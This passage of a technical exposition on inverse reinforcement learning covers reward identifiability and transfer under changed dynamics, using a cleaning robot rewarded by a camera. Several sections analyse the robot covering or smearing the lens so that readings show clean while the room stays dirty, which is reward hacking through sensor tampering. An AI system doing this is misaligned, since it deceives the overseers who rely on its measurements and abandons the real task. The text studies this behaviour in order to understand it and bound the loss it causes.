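The first row is the outcome reward, averaged over next states, and the second is the measurement reward. They differ only in the value of T. The third row explains the same robot's behavior as a preference for the act of cleaning, with no reward for a clean room. Cao and colleagues observe that many inverse reinforcement learning methods implicitly select something like this third explanation, because they model the demonstrator as if it did not look ahead.

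The reward in this theorem depends only on the state and action. Skalse and Abate point out that letting the reward also depend on the next state reveals ambiguity that Cao and colleagues' analysis does not capture. A noisy camera produces this kind of ambiguity.

### Sorting rewards into classes

Skalse and colleagues also state their condition for harmless ambiguity, given in the first section, in terms of classes. One can group rewards into classes that would produce the same data from a given source, or into classes that give the same answer in a given use. The data suffice for the use when the first grouping refines the second, meaning that each class in the first lies entirely inside one class in the second.

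For state rewards in the dirty room, the sets of optimal policies sort all rewards into three classes, according to whether r_C is above, equal to, or below r_D. If the observer wants an optimal policy for the same room, the data suffice, because all rewards in a class have the same optimal policies. If the building's manager wants the value of a covered camera, the data would have to distinguish every value of r_T. They don't, because the class r_C > r_D contains rewards with every possible r_T.

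The same comparison can rank data sources. One source is at least as informative as another if its classes always lie inside the other's. Some pairs can't be ranked this way, and Skalse and colleagues prove that combining the two sources in such a pair leaves less ambiguity than either alone.

Each class of rewards can be described by the changes to a reward that leave the data the same. One is potential shaping, another redistributes reward across possible next states, and a third changes the reward for transitions that never happen.

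Next-state redistribution replaces R₁ with any R₂ that has the same average over next states for every state and action, under the given dynamics. In the training room, cleaning succeeds with probability 0.8. The outcome reward gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, so it averages 0.8. A reward of 0 for success and 4 for failure also averages 0.8. This second reward is positive only when the room stays dirty, yet it leaves every Q-value in the training room unchanged. Transitions with probability 0 do not affect the average, so redistribution can give them any reward.

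Masking changes the reward freely on a chosen set of transitions. An impossible transition has probability 0 under the dynamics. An unreachable transition lies on no possible path from a starting state, even if it could happen to an agent already in the transition's first state. In the training room, the robot starts in D and has no way to cover the camera, so D → T is impossible and T → T is unreachable. T → T is still possible, because a covered camera would stay covered.

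The table lists what each source leaves undetermined, according to Skalse and colleagues' theorems. A trajectory is an infinite path from a starting state, and a fragment is a finite piece of a path that may begin anywhere. "Noisy" comparisons come from a judge whose probability of choosing the better of two paths rises with the difference in total reward, following the same exponential rule as a Boltzmann-rational agent.

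| Data, in unlimited amounts | Changes to the reward that the data leave open |
|---|---|
| Q-function | next-state redistribution |
| All optimal policies, or one that uses every optimal action | any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |
| Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy policy | next-state redistribution and potential shaping |
| Trajectories from a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy policy | the same, and a mask of unreachable transitions |
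| Trajectories from an optimal policy | any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states visited |
| Exact returns of trajectories | shaping with Φ = 0 in starting states, and a mask of unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectories | shaping with Φ equal in all starting states, and a mask of unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | a mask of impossible transitions |
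| Noiseless comparisons of trajectories | at least shaping with Φ equal in all starting states, positive scaling and a mask of unreachable transitions; the full set is unknown |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | a mask of impossible transitions, with anything from positive scaling to every order-preserving change that keeps 0 at 0, depending on the environment |
| Noiseless choices between gambles over trajectories | shaping with Φ equal in all starting states, positive scaling, and a mask of unreachable transitions |

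The first row follows from the Bellman equation, which can be rearranged to show that the average reward for each state and action equals the Q-value minus γ times the average value of the next state. The Q-function therefore determines those averages and nothing else about the reward. Boltzmann and maximum-entropy policies depend only on the differences between Q-values within a state, so adding a constant to all of a state's Q-values leaves the policy unchanged. These constants, which can differ between states, are the potential in the third row.

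Noisy comparisons of fragments leave very little undetermined because a judge can compare a single transition with an empty fragment, which has a total of 0. The transition's reward is the logarithm of the odds that the judge chooses it, divided by β. With β = 1, a judge picks a transition worth 1 over the empty fragment about 73 per cent of the time, and a transition worth 0 half the time. An observer who compares whole trajectories has no empty one to use as a zero point, so they learn only the differences between totals and can't detect shaping that adds the same constant to every total.

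Noise therefore makes these data more informative, because a judge who never made mistakes would reveal only which fragment is better, not by how much. But the result requires the exact frequency of each choice, so the judge has to repeat every comparison many times. Skalse and colleagues also stress that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and other kinds of error may not reveal the size of a difference.

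### An exact camera and a state nobody reaches

These theorems concern reward functions in general, so we have to work out where the camera example fits in the table. In the dirty room, the outcome and measurement rewards differ only on transitions that arrive in T. No path from D contains such a transition, so the measurement reward is the outcome reward with a mask of unreachable transitions.

Behaviour from D leaves that mask undetermined, and so do returns and comparisons of trajectories from D. The robot acts the same way under both rewards, every recording earns the same total, and a judge ranks every pair of recordings the same way. Combining these sources doesn't help, because each gives the same data under both rewards.

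Two rows of the table describe data that would distinguish the outcome reward from the measurement reward. Noisy comparisons of fragments leave undetermined only the rewards of impossible transitions, and T → T is possible. A judge could watch a clip in which the lens is already covered and stays covered for one more step. With β = 1, someone who judges by outcomes would choose this clip over an empty one half the time, and someone who judges by readings would choose it 73 per cent of the time. A Q-function known in every state would also distinguish the rewards, because all the Q-values in T are 0 under the outcome reward and 10 under the measurement reward (at the optimum, as in the first section). But letting the robot run from D would not produce the clip with the covered lens. Somebody would have to climb up and cover the lens, and the data would then no longer come from the training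 room as it was.

This solution also depends on the cover staying in place. If it always fell off within one step, every action in T would lead straight back to D, and no transition into T would be possible. The two rewards would then differ only on impossible transitions, so none of the sources in the table could distinguish them, even if some clips began in T.

### A noisy camera that the robot cannot influence

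Now suppose nobody can cover the camera, but it makes mistakes. It reads a clean room as clean with probability 0.9 (its hit rate) and a dirty room as clean with probability 0.2 (its false-alarm rate). These rates are the same whatever the robot does, and each error is independent of earlier ones. We remove T, and the state now records both the room and the reading. The rest of the training room is unchanged.

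| Room | Reading | Probability of this reading in such a room | Outcome reward | 0.2 + 0.7 × outcome reward | Measurement reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| clean | dirty | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| dirty | clean | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| dirty | dirty | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Unlike the exact camera, this one produces rewards that disagree during ordinary training. A successful cleaning goes unrewarded one time in ten, and a dirty room earns a reward one time in five. Masking can't describe a disagreement that happens this often. But let p be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a clean room. The average measurement reward is

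0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p.

The fifth column of the table has the same average, because the average outcome reward is p. The measurement reward is therefore a next-state redistribution of 0.2 plus 0.7 times the outcome reward. Multiplying by 0.7 is positive scaling, and adding 0.2 to every step is potential shaping with Φ = −2.

A policy with outcome total J therefore has a measurement total of 0.7J + 2. Always cleaning earns 9.76 in clean rooms and 8.83 in clean readings, while waiting forever earns 0 in clean rooms and 2 in clean readings. Because the measurement total increases with J, both totals rank all policies in the same order. In general, the slope is h − f, where h is the camera's hit rate and f is its false-alarm rate. The rankings therefore match whenever the camera is more likely to report a clean room when the room is clean than when it is dirty, even if it makes many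 errors.

A model can leave the reading out of the state and instead treat the reward for each transition as random, with the camera's errors as part of the randomness. Skalse and colleagues note that this adds an ambiguity much like next-state redistribution, since ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the average reward. This ambiguity would matter to a designer who cares about risk. For example, a robot in a clean room receives an outcome reward of exactly 1 on every step, but its measurement reward keeps switching between 1 and 0.

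### When actions change the camera's errors

The derivation holds only if error rates don't depend on the action. Suppose "cover" smears the lens for one step, so that a dirty room reads as clean with probability q instead of 0.2. Covering doesn't change the room, so it is exactly as good as waiting under the outcome reward, but better by q − 0.2 under the measurement reward. No rescaling can turn a difference of 0 into a positive one, and shaping and redistribution don't change such differences. The two rewards can therefore already be distinguished in training.

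How easily an observer can tell whether a robot pursues readings or clean rooms depends on how the robot chooses its actions. With q = 0.5 and β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational robot that pursues readings covers the lens exp(0.3), or about 1.35, times as often as it waits, while one that pursues clean rooms chooses the two equally often. An optimal robot always cleans at q = 0.5 under either reward. Cleaning at once yields 8.83 in readings, and covering the lens first yields q + 0.9 × 8.83, so an optimal robot that pursues readings covers the lens only when q exceeds about 0.88. A small influence on the sensor can therefore be present throughout training without showing up in good demonstrations.

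### Data that separate the rewards under a noisy camera

If the robot can't affect the errors, its behaviour doesn't show whether it pursues clean readings or 0.2 + 0.7 times the outcome reward. Only an observer who knows β can infer the factor 0.7 from that behaviour. A Boltzmann-rational robot with β = 1 cleans a dirty room about 57 per cent of the time if it pursues the original outcome reward and about 50 per cent of the time if it pursues readings. An observer who doesn't know β can explain the 50 per cent equally well with the original outcome reward and β = 0.7.

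Comparisons do separate the two, provided the judge sees the room itself. Take one clip in which the robot cleans the room but the camera reads it as dirty, and another in which cleaning fails but the camera reads the room as clean. With β = 1, someone who judges by outcomes prefers the first clip about 73 per cent of the time, while someone who judges by readings prefers it about 27 per cent of the time. Rescaling can't reconcile these preferences, because they point in opposite directions.

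Such pairs are rare in ordinary footage. A cleaning attempt produces a clean room with a dirty reading with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and a dirty room with a clean reading with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Two attempts chosen at random form an opposed pair with probability 2 × 0.08 × 0.04 = 0.0064, less than once in 150 pairs. A designer who wants to know which reward the judge applies would do better to select attempts that the camera misread.

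Exact returns also distinguish the rewards if the person assigning the scores has inspected the room. Suppose that on one path the first attempt succeeds but the camera reads the room as dirty, and that on another the first attempt fails but the camera reads the room as clean, and the second attempt succeeds. If all later readings are correct, the outcome totals for the two paths are 10 and 9 respectively, and the measurement totals are 9 and 10. Comparing policies by their average totals doesn't distinguish the rewards, because redistribution preserves those averages. Comparisons also don't help if the judge has only the camera's readings.

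| Data | Exact camera, T out of reach | Noisy camera, error rates independent of the action |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour from D | does not separate the rewards | does not separate them after rescaling |
| Returns or comparisons of trajectories from D, with the room in view | does not separate them | separates them |
| Comparisons of fragments, with the room in view | separates them only if some fragments begin in T and the cover stays on | separates them |
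| Comparisons of policies by average total | does not separate them | does not separate them |

More camera errors would thus give a careful judge more cases in which the camera's reading and the actual outcome disagree. If the camera is exact, the judge sees no such cases unless someone creates the conditions for one.

### What the ambiguity costs in an unchanged environment

As the first section noted, the ambiguity in demonstrations does not stop a designer from finding an optimal policy for the same environment. Skalse and colleagues show that the same holds for unlimited data consisting of either trajectories with their exact returns or noisy comparisons of trajectories or fragments. Very many different rewards have the same optimal policies, and for most data sources, the rewards that fit the data equally well form a much smaller set within that group.

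Noiseless comparisons of fragments are the exception, because they can leave the better action undetermined. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1, a risky one gives 3 or 0 with equal probability, and nothing happens afterward. The risky action is better, with an average reward of 1.5. Replacing the 3 with 1.5 changes no comparison between fragments, because the three rewards stay in the same order. But the risky action now averages 0.75, so the safe one is better. Rankings of single paths, even from a judge who never errs, can't show whether the larger reward is large enough to justify the risk, but choices between gambles would.

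Skalse and colleagues add that real training often fails to find the best policy, so it may be prudent to preserve the order of all policies, not just which one is best. In a fixed environment, noisy demonstrations and noisy comparisons preserve this order because, from one fixed starting state, shaping shifts every policy's total reward by the same amount, while redistribution and changes to the reward on unreachable transitions leave the total unchanged. Optimal demonstrations do not guarantee the order. For example, a robot that always cleans fits a reward that penalizes covering by 1 and waiting by 5, but it also fits one with the penalties swapped. An imperfect learner that sometimes fails to clean could then either cover or wait, depending on which reward it had learned.

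The result for optimal demonstrators also assumes that they use every optimal action at least occasionally. If there are two equally good ways to clean a room and the demonstrator uses only one, the observer will wrongly infer that the other is worse. Skalse and colleagues consider this a mild error, because no bad action is optimal under the learned reward.

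## What happens when the dynamics change

In an unchanged environment, a designer can optimise either reward and get a robot that cleans. Suppose the designer then uses the measurement reward in a second building, identical to the first except that the camera hangs low enough for the robot to reach. There, "cover" always leads from D to T. "Clean" and "wait" work as before, and no action leads out of C or T.

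### The robot reaches the camera

Under the measurement reward, covering the lens produces a clean reading immediately and on every later step, for a total of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Cleaning succeeds four times in five, and after a failure the robot can still cover the lens, so cleaning is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 10 = 9.8.

| Action in D, second building | Value, outcome reward | Value, measurement reward |
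|---|---|---|
| clean | 9.76 | 9.8 |
| cover | 0 | 10 |
| wait | 8.78 | 9 |

A robot that maximises the measurement reward therefore covers the camera, and the room stays dirty forever. The outcome value falls from 9.76 to 0, while the measured value rises from 9.76 to 10. Anyone who monitored the second building only through its camera would think the robot had improved.

Covering the lens beats cleaning by only 0.2, and only because cleaning sometimes fails. If an attempt to cover the lens succeeds with probability q, the robot picks whichever action more reliably produces a clean reading, because C and T are worth the same in readings. It cleans when q is below 0.8 and covers when q is above 0.8. A trial in a building where q is 0.79 would therefore show no loss, even though the entire outcome value would be lost at 0.81.

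A robot that kept its old policy would go on cleaning. The loss appears when someone re-optimises the reward under the new dynamics, but being able to do that is a large part of why people learn a reward at all. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the field's motivation to the idea that the reward, not the policy, is the most transferable description of a task.

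### One reward, two averages

The second building is an extreme case because it includes a reachable state that never came up in training. Skalse and colleagues remark that when the reachable states are very different, the learned reward depends mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias, which is its built-in tendency to select some rewards over others that fit equally well. They also prove (Theorem 4.2) that much smaller changes cause similar problems.

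Take any true reward R₁, any training dynamics and any new dynamics, and write down an arbitrary number L(s, a) for each state and action. Then some reward R₂ meets both of these conditions:

- Under the training dynamics, R₂ has the same average over next states as R₁ at every state and action.
- Under the new dynamics, R₂ has the average L(s, a) at every state and action where the two dynamics differ.

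The first condition makes R₂ a next-state redistribution of R₁, so the two rewards have the same Q-values in training, and no demonstrator of the three standard kinds can reveal which is true. Under the second condition, R₂ can have any average value wherever the dynamics have changed.

The proof needs only a little linear algebra. Fix a state and an action. Let p list the old probabilities of the next states, q the new ones, and r the true rewards for reaching them. We want a list of rewards x with

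p · x = p · r and q · x = L(s, a).

These two equations could conflict only if q were a multiple of p. Because the entries of each list sum to 1, that multiple would have to be 1, so q would equal p. Two different probability distributions are therefore always linearly independent, and the equations have a solution. The same construction works separately for every state and action, because each has its own entries in the reward function. Where the dynamics have not changed, R₂ can keep the values of R₁.

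For "cover" in D, p assigns probability 1 to D and q assigns probability 1 to T. The equations reduce to x_D = 0 and x_T = L, so any reward for reaching T fits the data. The outcome reward is the solution with L = 0, and the measurement reward is the solution with L = 1.

The theorem also applies when worn brushes reduce the chance that cleaning succeeds from 0.8 to 0.3. Suppose a reward gives 2.32 for a successful cleaning and −5.28 for a failed one, and matches the outcome reward everywhere else. In training, its average for cleaning is 0.8 × 2.32 − 0.2 × 5.28 = 0.8, the same as under the outcome reward. With worn brushes, the average is 0.3 × 2.32 − 0.7 × 5.28 = −3. The later steps in a clean room add only 0.3 × 9 = 2.7, so the robot does better by waiting, and the room stays dirty.

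Yet, as the shaping test showed, worn brushes cause no problem for the two rewards this example began with. The theorem covers every reward that fits the training data, including some much stranger than a camera's. That is a problem for a designer who uses whatever reward a learning algorithm returns, but a designer choosing between one particular outcome reward and one particular measurement reward needs a narrower analysis.

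### Maximal error after a minimal change

Skalse and Abate's Theorem 52 applies to any data source that next-state redistribution leaves unchanged, which includes all three standard behavioural models. If the new dynamics differ from the old ones anywhere, then some rewards that fit the data have different optimal policies from one another under the new dynamics. The same construction produces such a pair, starting from a state and action where the dynamics changed. If the action is not optimal there, a high enough L makes it optimal, and if it is optimal, a low enough L makes it suboptimal.

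Theorem 53 is the counterpart of Skalse and Abate's result about a changed discount and uses the same distance between rewards. Whatever the demonstrator does, there are rewards that fit its behaviour but are at the maximum distance of 1 from each other under the new dynamics, or arbitrarily close to it. A slight change to the dynamics in a single state is enough. The proof uses a reward R† that averages zero at every state and action in training but gives some policies higher value than others in deployment. Adding any multiple αR† to the true reward does not change the data. With a large positive α, the sum ranks policies in deployment almost exactly as R† does, and a large negative α almost exactly reverses that ranking.

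Skalse and Abate illustrate this with an agent that moves on a grid whose edges wrap around. In training the floor is slippery, so an agent that tries to go right ends up to the right, above right or below right with equal probability, and likewise for the other directions. In deployment the agent goes exactly where it intends. They describe two rewards that are equivalent on the slippery floor, where both give an average of 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left, and 0 for trying to go up or down. In deployment, the first rewards going right and the second rewards going left. The following numbers produce such a pair.

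| Move that actually happens | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| straight right | 1 | −1 |
| diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| straight up or down | 0 | 0 |
| diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| straight left | −1 | 1 |

On the slippery floor, trying to go right earns (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1 under the first reward and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under the second. On the dry floor the diagonal moves never happen, so trying to go right earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

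This is a big change in the dynamics, however, because the probability of a straight move rises from one third to 1. Suppose the floor dries only a little, so that this probability rises by 0.01 and the probability of each diagonal falls by 0.005. The second reward then averages 0.97 for trying to go right, which is hardly an error. A reward that fits the training data and averages −1 on the slightly drier floor would need to give about −132 for a straight move to the right and about +68 for each diagonal. The theorem's error can stay maximal as the change shrinks only because the rewards, like the multiplier α, may grow without limit.

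### Rewards that cannot grow

The same trade-off is easier to see with two next states. In training, an action leads to each with probability 0.5, and in deployment the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49. The true reward is 0 for both. A learned reward that fits must average 0 in training, so it gives x for the first state and −x for the second. Its average in deployment is 0.51x − 0.49x = 0.02x, so an error of 1 requires rewards of +50 and −50.

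No camera that pays 0 or 1 can produce such numbers. Both rewards in the dirty room lie between 0 and 1, and this limits how far apart they can drift. The limit isn't stated in either paper, but it takes one line to derive. Let d be the measurement reward minus the outcome reward for each next state, and suppose the two agree on average in training, so that the sum of p × d is 0. Then in deployment

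sum of q × d = sum of (q − p) × d ≤ sum of |q − p|,

because d is never larger than 1 in size. The same limit holds for the negative direction. The sum on the right is the L1 distance between the old and the new dynamics at that state and action, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions that share no next state. In the example it is 0.02. The rewards reach this limit if the camera pays 1 and 0 for the two states while the outcomes deserve 0 and 1, since the averages are then 0.51 and 0.49.

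Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of candidate rewards can avoid some of their negative results, provided that the true reward belongs to the restricted set and the learning algorithm always returns a reward from it. A designer who writes both rewards by hand, each with values of 0 or 1, meets these conditions automatically. For a reward model that can output any number, someone has to impose the restriction and have grounds to believe that the true reward satisfies it.

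Other positive results also restrict the problem. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves bounds on the loss after the dynamics change, assuming the reward depends only on the state and action and is the same in both environments. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a sufficient condition for a reward learned from a single expert to transfer when the dynamics change slightly.

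Limiting the size of rewards does not, however, guarantee a small distance in the sense of Theorem 53. In the two-state example, suppose a safe alternative has a reward of 0.5. One candidate reward assigns 1 and 0 to the two next states, and another assigns 0 and 1. In training, the risky and safe actions are equally good under both candidates. In deployment, the risky action is better by 0.01 under the first and worse by 0.01 under the second. The candidates then rank the actions in opposite orders, so the distance between them is maximal, but choosing the wrong action loses only 0.01 each time. The loss is therefore the better quantity to bound for a designer who wants to know how much reward a mistake would lose.

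### From a difference in reward to a loss

Let ε be the largest expected difference between the two rewards at any state and action under the new dynamics. On each step, a policy's expected measurement reward then differs from its expected outcome reward by at most ε. With discounting, the totals differ by at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).

This is the reward part of a standard result, the simulation lemma, which bounds how much a policy's value can differ between two models of an environment. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) gives the full version, which has a second term for errors in the dynamics. That term is zero here because both rewards are evaluated under the same new dynamics.

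Now compare the best policy for outcomes with the policy that is optimal for the measurement reward. Switching from the outcome reward to the measurement reward lowers the first policy's value by at most ε/(1 − γ). Under the measurement reward the second policy is at least as good as the first. Switching back to the outcome reward lowers the second policy's value by at most another ε/(1 − γ). Hence

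loss ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ).

With an L1 distance of ε = 0.02 and a discount of γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 0.4, compared with a maximum possible value of 10. The bound stops being informative once ε reaches 0.5, because rewards between 0 and 1 can never produce a loss above 1/(1 − γ).

In the second building ε is 1, so the formula gives a bound of 20. The measurement reward there is never below the outcome reward, so the first switch adds no loss and the bound halves to 10. The actual loss was 9.76.

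The derivation of the limit on ε assumed that the two rewards agree on average in training, but the limit requires them to agree at every state and action, including states that training never reached. In a third building, reaching for the camera in a clean room has a 1 per cent chance of bringing down plaster that dirties the floor and permanently blocks the lens, which is a transition from C to T. The readings stay clean whatever a robot in C does, so reaching for the camera on every step is an optimal policy under the measurement reward. The outcome value of that policy from C is 0.99/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99), about 9.08, which is 0.92 less than the value of leaving the camera alone.

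The L1 distance at the changed state and action is only 0.02, so a careless use of the bound would put the loss at 0.4 at most. That limit doesn't hold because the rewards never agreed in T. They differ by 1 on every step there, and they did in training too, but the difference didn't show because no robot was in T.

Potential shaping fixes the calculation. In the table for the shaping test, the difference between the two rewards matches a shaping term with Φ(T) = −10 on every transition that was possible in training. Subtracting that term from the measurement reward changes no optimal policy and leaves a difference of 0 for staying in T and 10 for entering it. The expected difference is then 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 for the action that changed and 0 elsewhere. It is never negative, so the halved bound applies and gives 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, just above the actual loss of 0.92. At this discount, a small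 chance of entering a state that training never reached can count ten times as much as an equal shift in probability between familiar states.

### Why an average is not enough

The bound is worthless if ε is set to the average difference between the two rewards in logged training data, even though that average is easy to estimate. A policy's measurement value minus its outcome value is the sum, over all states and actions, of the expected difference between the rewards there multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy visits that state and takes that action. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) derives an identity of the same form for errors in a simulator's dynamics. Because the visit counts come from the policy being evaluated, an average over the demonstrator's visits gives the difference only for the demonstrator, and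 the newly optimised policy may visit entirely different states and actions.

The measurement reward is the outcome reward plus the amount by which the measurement overstates the outcome. Between two actions with equally good outcomes, an agent optimising the measurement reward therefore systematically takes the one that is overstated more. If a change in the dynamics inflates the sensor's reading for only one action in a thousand, optimisation still tends to favour that action.

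In training, the noisy camera from the previous section gives a measurement reward that averages 0.2 + 0.7 × the outcome reward, but this formula can be far off in deployment. There, "cover" smears the lens for one step, which raises the probability that a dirty room reads as clean from 0.2 to 0.9. The average measurement reward is then 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 higher than the formula gives for "cover" in a dirty room, and matches the formula for everything else.

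Suppose the demonstrator tried to cover the lens in 1 per cent of its steps in a dirty room. Because the room was soon clean, these attempts make up about 0.12 per cent of its discounted steps, and the average difference is below 0.001. Using this average as ε gives a loss bound below 0.02. But a robot that smears the lens on every step collects 0.9 × 10 = 9 in clean readings, while one that cleans collects 8.83. The optimal robot for the measurement reward therefore smears the lens for ever, and its value under the reward 0.2 + 0.7 × the outcome reward is 2, compared with 8.83 for the robot that cleans. The loss of 6.83 is several hundred times the bound computed from the average. The maximum difference of 0.7 gives a bound of 7 in the halved form, which again applies because the difference is never negative.

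For this reason, statements of the simulation lemma, such as the one in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026), take the maximum over all states and actions. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds a related effect for learned rewards. The loss an error causes under new dynamics depends on how sensitive the optimal policy there is to that error, and errors that remain large after training are amplified in the loss if they matter in the new environment.

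A maximum is harder to estimate than an average because it may occur at an action nobody has tried. Looking for ways the agent could affect the sensor is therefore a better way to estimate ε than collecting more ordinary footage.

### Changes that leave the sensor channel alone

The L1 distance measures every change in the dynamics, including changes unrelated to the sensor. For example, worn brushes move half of the probability for "clean" from one next state to the other, which is an L1 distance of 1. The outcome reward and the measurement reward still recommend the same policy because the wear does not affect the sensor channel.

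Let p now be the probability that an action leaves the room clean, which is also its average outcome reward, and let h and f be the camera's hit rate and false-alarm rate. As with the noisy camera, the action's average measurement reward is f + (h − f)p. New dynamics can change p by any amount, for example if the brushes wear out or clean rooms get dirty again. If h and f stay the same for every state and action, and h is greater than f, the two rewards still rank all policies in the same order.

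If the channel does change, only its change enters the difference. Write h' and f' for the new rates at some state and action. The average measurement reward there differs from f + (h − f) × the average outcome reward by

(h' − h)p + (f' − f)(1 − p).

In absolute value, this weighted average is at most the larger of the two changes. If neither rate has changed by more than 0.01 at any state and action, then ε is at most 0.01 and the loss is at most 0.2 at a discount of 0.9. Dividing by h − f = 0.7 gives a maximum loss of about 0.29 in units of the outcome reward, out of a possible 9.76. This bound holds however the rest of the building has changed.

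| Change in deployment | Effect on the channel | Can one reward replace the other for choosing a policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Brushes wear out, or clean rooms get dirty again | none | yes |
| Camera ages, and f rises from 0.2 to 0.3 everywhere | same for all actions | yes, although the values change |
| Camera fails so badly that h falls below f everywhere | same for all actions | no, the ranking reverses |
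| Camera sees worse at night | varies with the time of day | not if the robot can trade a clean room by day for one at night |
| Robot can cover or smear the lens | depends on the action | no guarantee; it fails once tampering pays better than cleaning |

A fixed channel is therefore sufficient, but slightly stronger than necessary. An ageing camera does not harm the choice of policy as long as it ages the same way whatever the robot does. The fourth row is different because the reward based on readings is lower for a clean room at night than by day, while the outcome reward is the same.

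The channel must be defined here as the probability of a reading given the outcome, across every situation the robot can bring about. In both buildings, a camera with a covered lens would read a dirty room as clean with probability 1. The robot couldn't cover the lens in the first building, so the probability of a clean reading given a dirty room was 0 in every situation it could reach. In the second building, it can raise that probability to 1 by covering the lens. An engineer who inspected only the camera would miss this change, because the device is the same in both buildings and the difference is in the height of its bracket.

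## Whether restricting rewards to states removes the ambiguity

The negative results in the previous section rely on rewards that can differ between next states after the same action. The construction in Theorem 4.2, for example, raises the reward for one next state and lowers it for another while keeping the training average the same. Forbidding such rewards blocks the construction, as Skalse and Abate point out. If every candidate reward has the form R(s, a), no two candidates differ by next-state redistribution, and Theorems 52 and 53 no longer apply.

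Some ambiguity remains even if the restriction applies to both the true reward and the learning algorithm. Skalse and Abate observe that a shaping term averaged under the training dynamics is a function of state and action, so the restricted class still includes it. Such a term made an agent choose the wrong action in the earlier example where two actions swapped destinations. A stronger restriction removes the action from the reward as well.

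### A guarantee for rewards on states

In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) proposed learning a reward r'(s) that depends only on the current state. They call a learned reward disentangled, with respect to a true reward and a set of dynamics, if both rewards have the same optimal policy under all dynamics in the set. In the terms used here, such a reward transfers with no loss. Their demonstrator maximises reward plus entropy, so its optimal policy is unique.

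Their main theorem assumes that the true reward also depends only on the state, that r' explains the demonstrator's behaviour in training, and that the training dynamics link all states. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state, or if both are linked to a third state. Under these assumptions, r' is disentangled with respect to all dynamics.

1. Both rewards produce the same policy in training, so their Q-functions differ only by some function f(s) of the state.
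2. Substituting this into the Bellman equation gives r'(s) − r(s) = γ × (average of f(s') after action a) − f(s), for every state and every action.
3. The left side does not contain the action, so the average of f(s') must be the same whichever action the agent takes. Fu and colleagues conclude that f has the same value in every state the agent can reach from s.
4. The links carry this equality from state to state until f equals one number k everywhere. Then r' = r − (1 − γ)k, and a constant does not change the optimal policy.

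According to a second theorem, meant as the converse, a reward that is disentangled with respect to all dynamics must depend only on the state. This is too strong as stated, because the reward r(s) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) depends on the next state but, by Ng and colleagues' theorem, has the same optimal policies as r(s) under any dynamics. The converse does hold for rewards of the form r'(s, a). Under dynamics where all actions have the same effect, the right side of the equation in step 2 is the same for every action, so r' cannot depend on the action.

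### The algorithm and its transfer tests

Fu and colleagues' algorithm, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning or AIRL, trains an agent and a classifier against each other. The classifier learns to tell the demonstrator's transitions from the agent's, and the agent learns to make them indistinguishable. The classifier's probability that a transition came from the demonstrator is

exp(F)/(exp(F) + π(a|s)), with F = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s),

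where π is the agent's current policy. Once the agent behaves exactly like the demonstrator, the best the classifier can do is answer one half every time, which makes F equal to log π(a|s). For this kind of demonstrator, that is the advantage Q(s, a) − V(s), the amount by which an action beats the value of its state. An advantage is a poor reward to take elsewhere, because it pays the agent for copying the demonstrator's actions even where they have stopped being useful. The split into g and h is there to separate the two. In deterministic environments with a state-only true reward, Fu and colleagues show that g recovers the reward and h the value function, each up to a constant. The designer keeps g.

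The first experiment used randomly generated problems with 16 states and 4 actions, where only state 0 gave a reward. When the reward term g depended only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward, and optimizing that reward under a new transition matrix produced an optimal policy. When g could also depend on the action, AIRL learned a shaped advantage, and the resulting policy was only slightly better than acting at random.

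*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports two larger tests with simulated bodies. In one, a point mass had to reach a goal in a small maze, where a wall forced it to go round on the left in training and on the right in the test. In the other, a four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and the experimenters then shrank and disabled its two front legs. In both tests, they learned a reward in the original environment and used it to train a new policy in the altered one. The scores are means over five runs, and higher is better.

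| Method | Altered maze | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, reward on states | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, reward on states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL, reward on states | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, reward on states and actions | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL, copying the old policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Training on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward was almost as good as the true one. In the ant task, it was the only learned reward that led the ant to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, but the ant reached only about 41 per cent of the score available with the true reward. GAN-GCL, an adversarial method that judges whole trajectories, failed even with a state-only reward, so the restriction does not help an algorithm that cannot learn the task.

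The restriction also lowered performance on a task without transfer. On Half-Cheetah, a standard running task, AIRL scored 1839.8 when rewards could depend on states and actions, but 891.9 when they could depend only on states.

These experiments test transfer by moving walls and disabling legs. None of them changes how a sensor relates to what the designer wants, so they are evidence about transfer in general but provide little evidence about whether a learned reward tracks an outcome or a camera's measurement of it.

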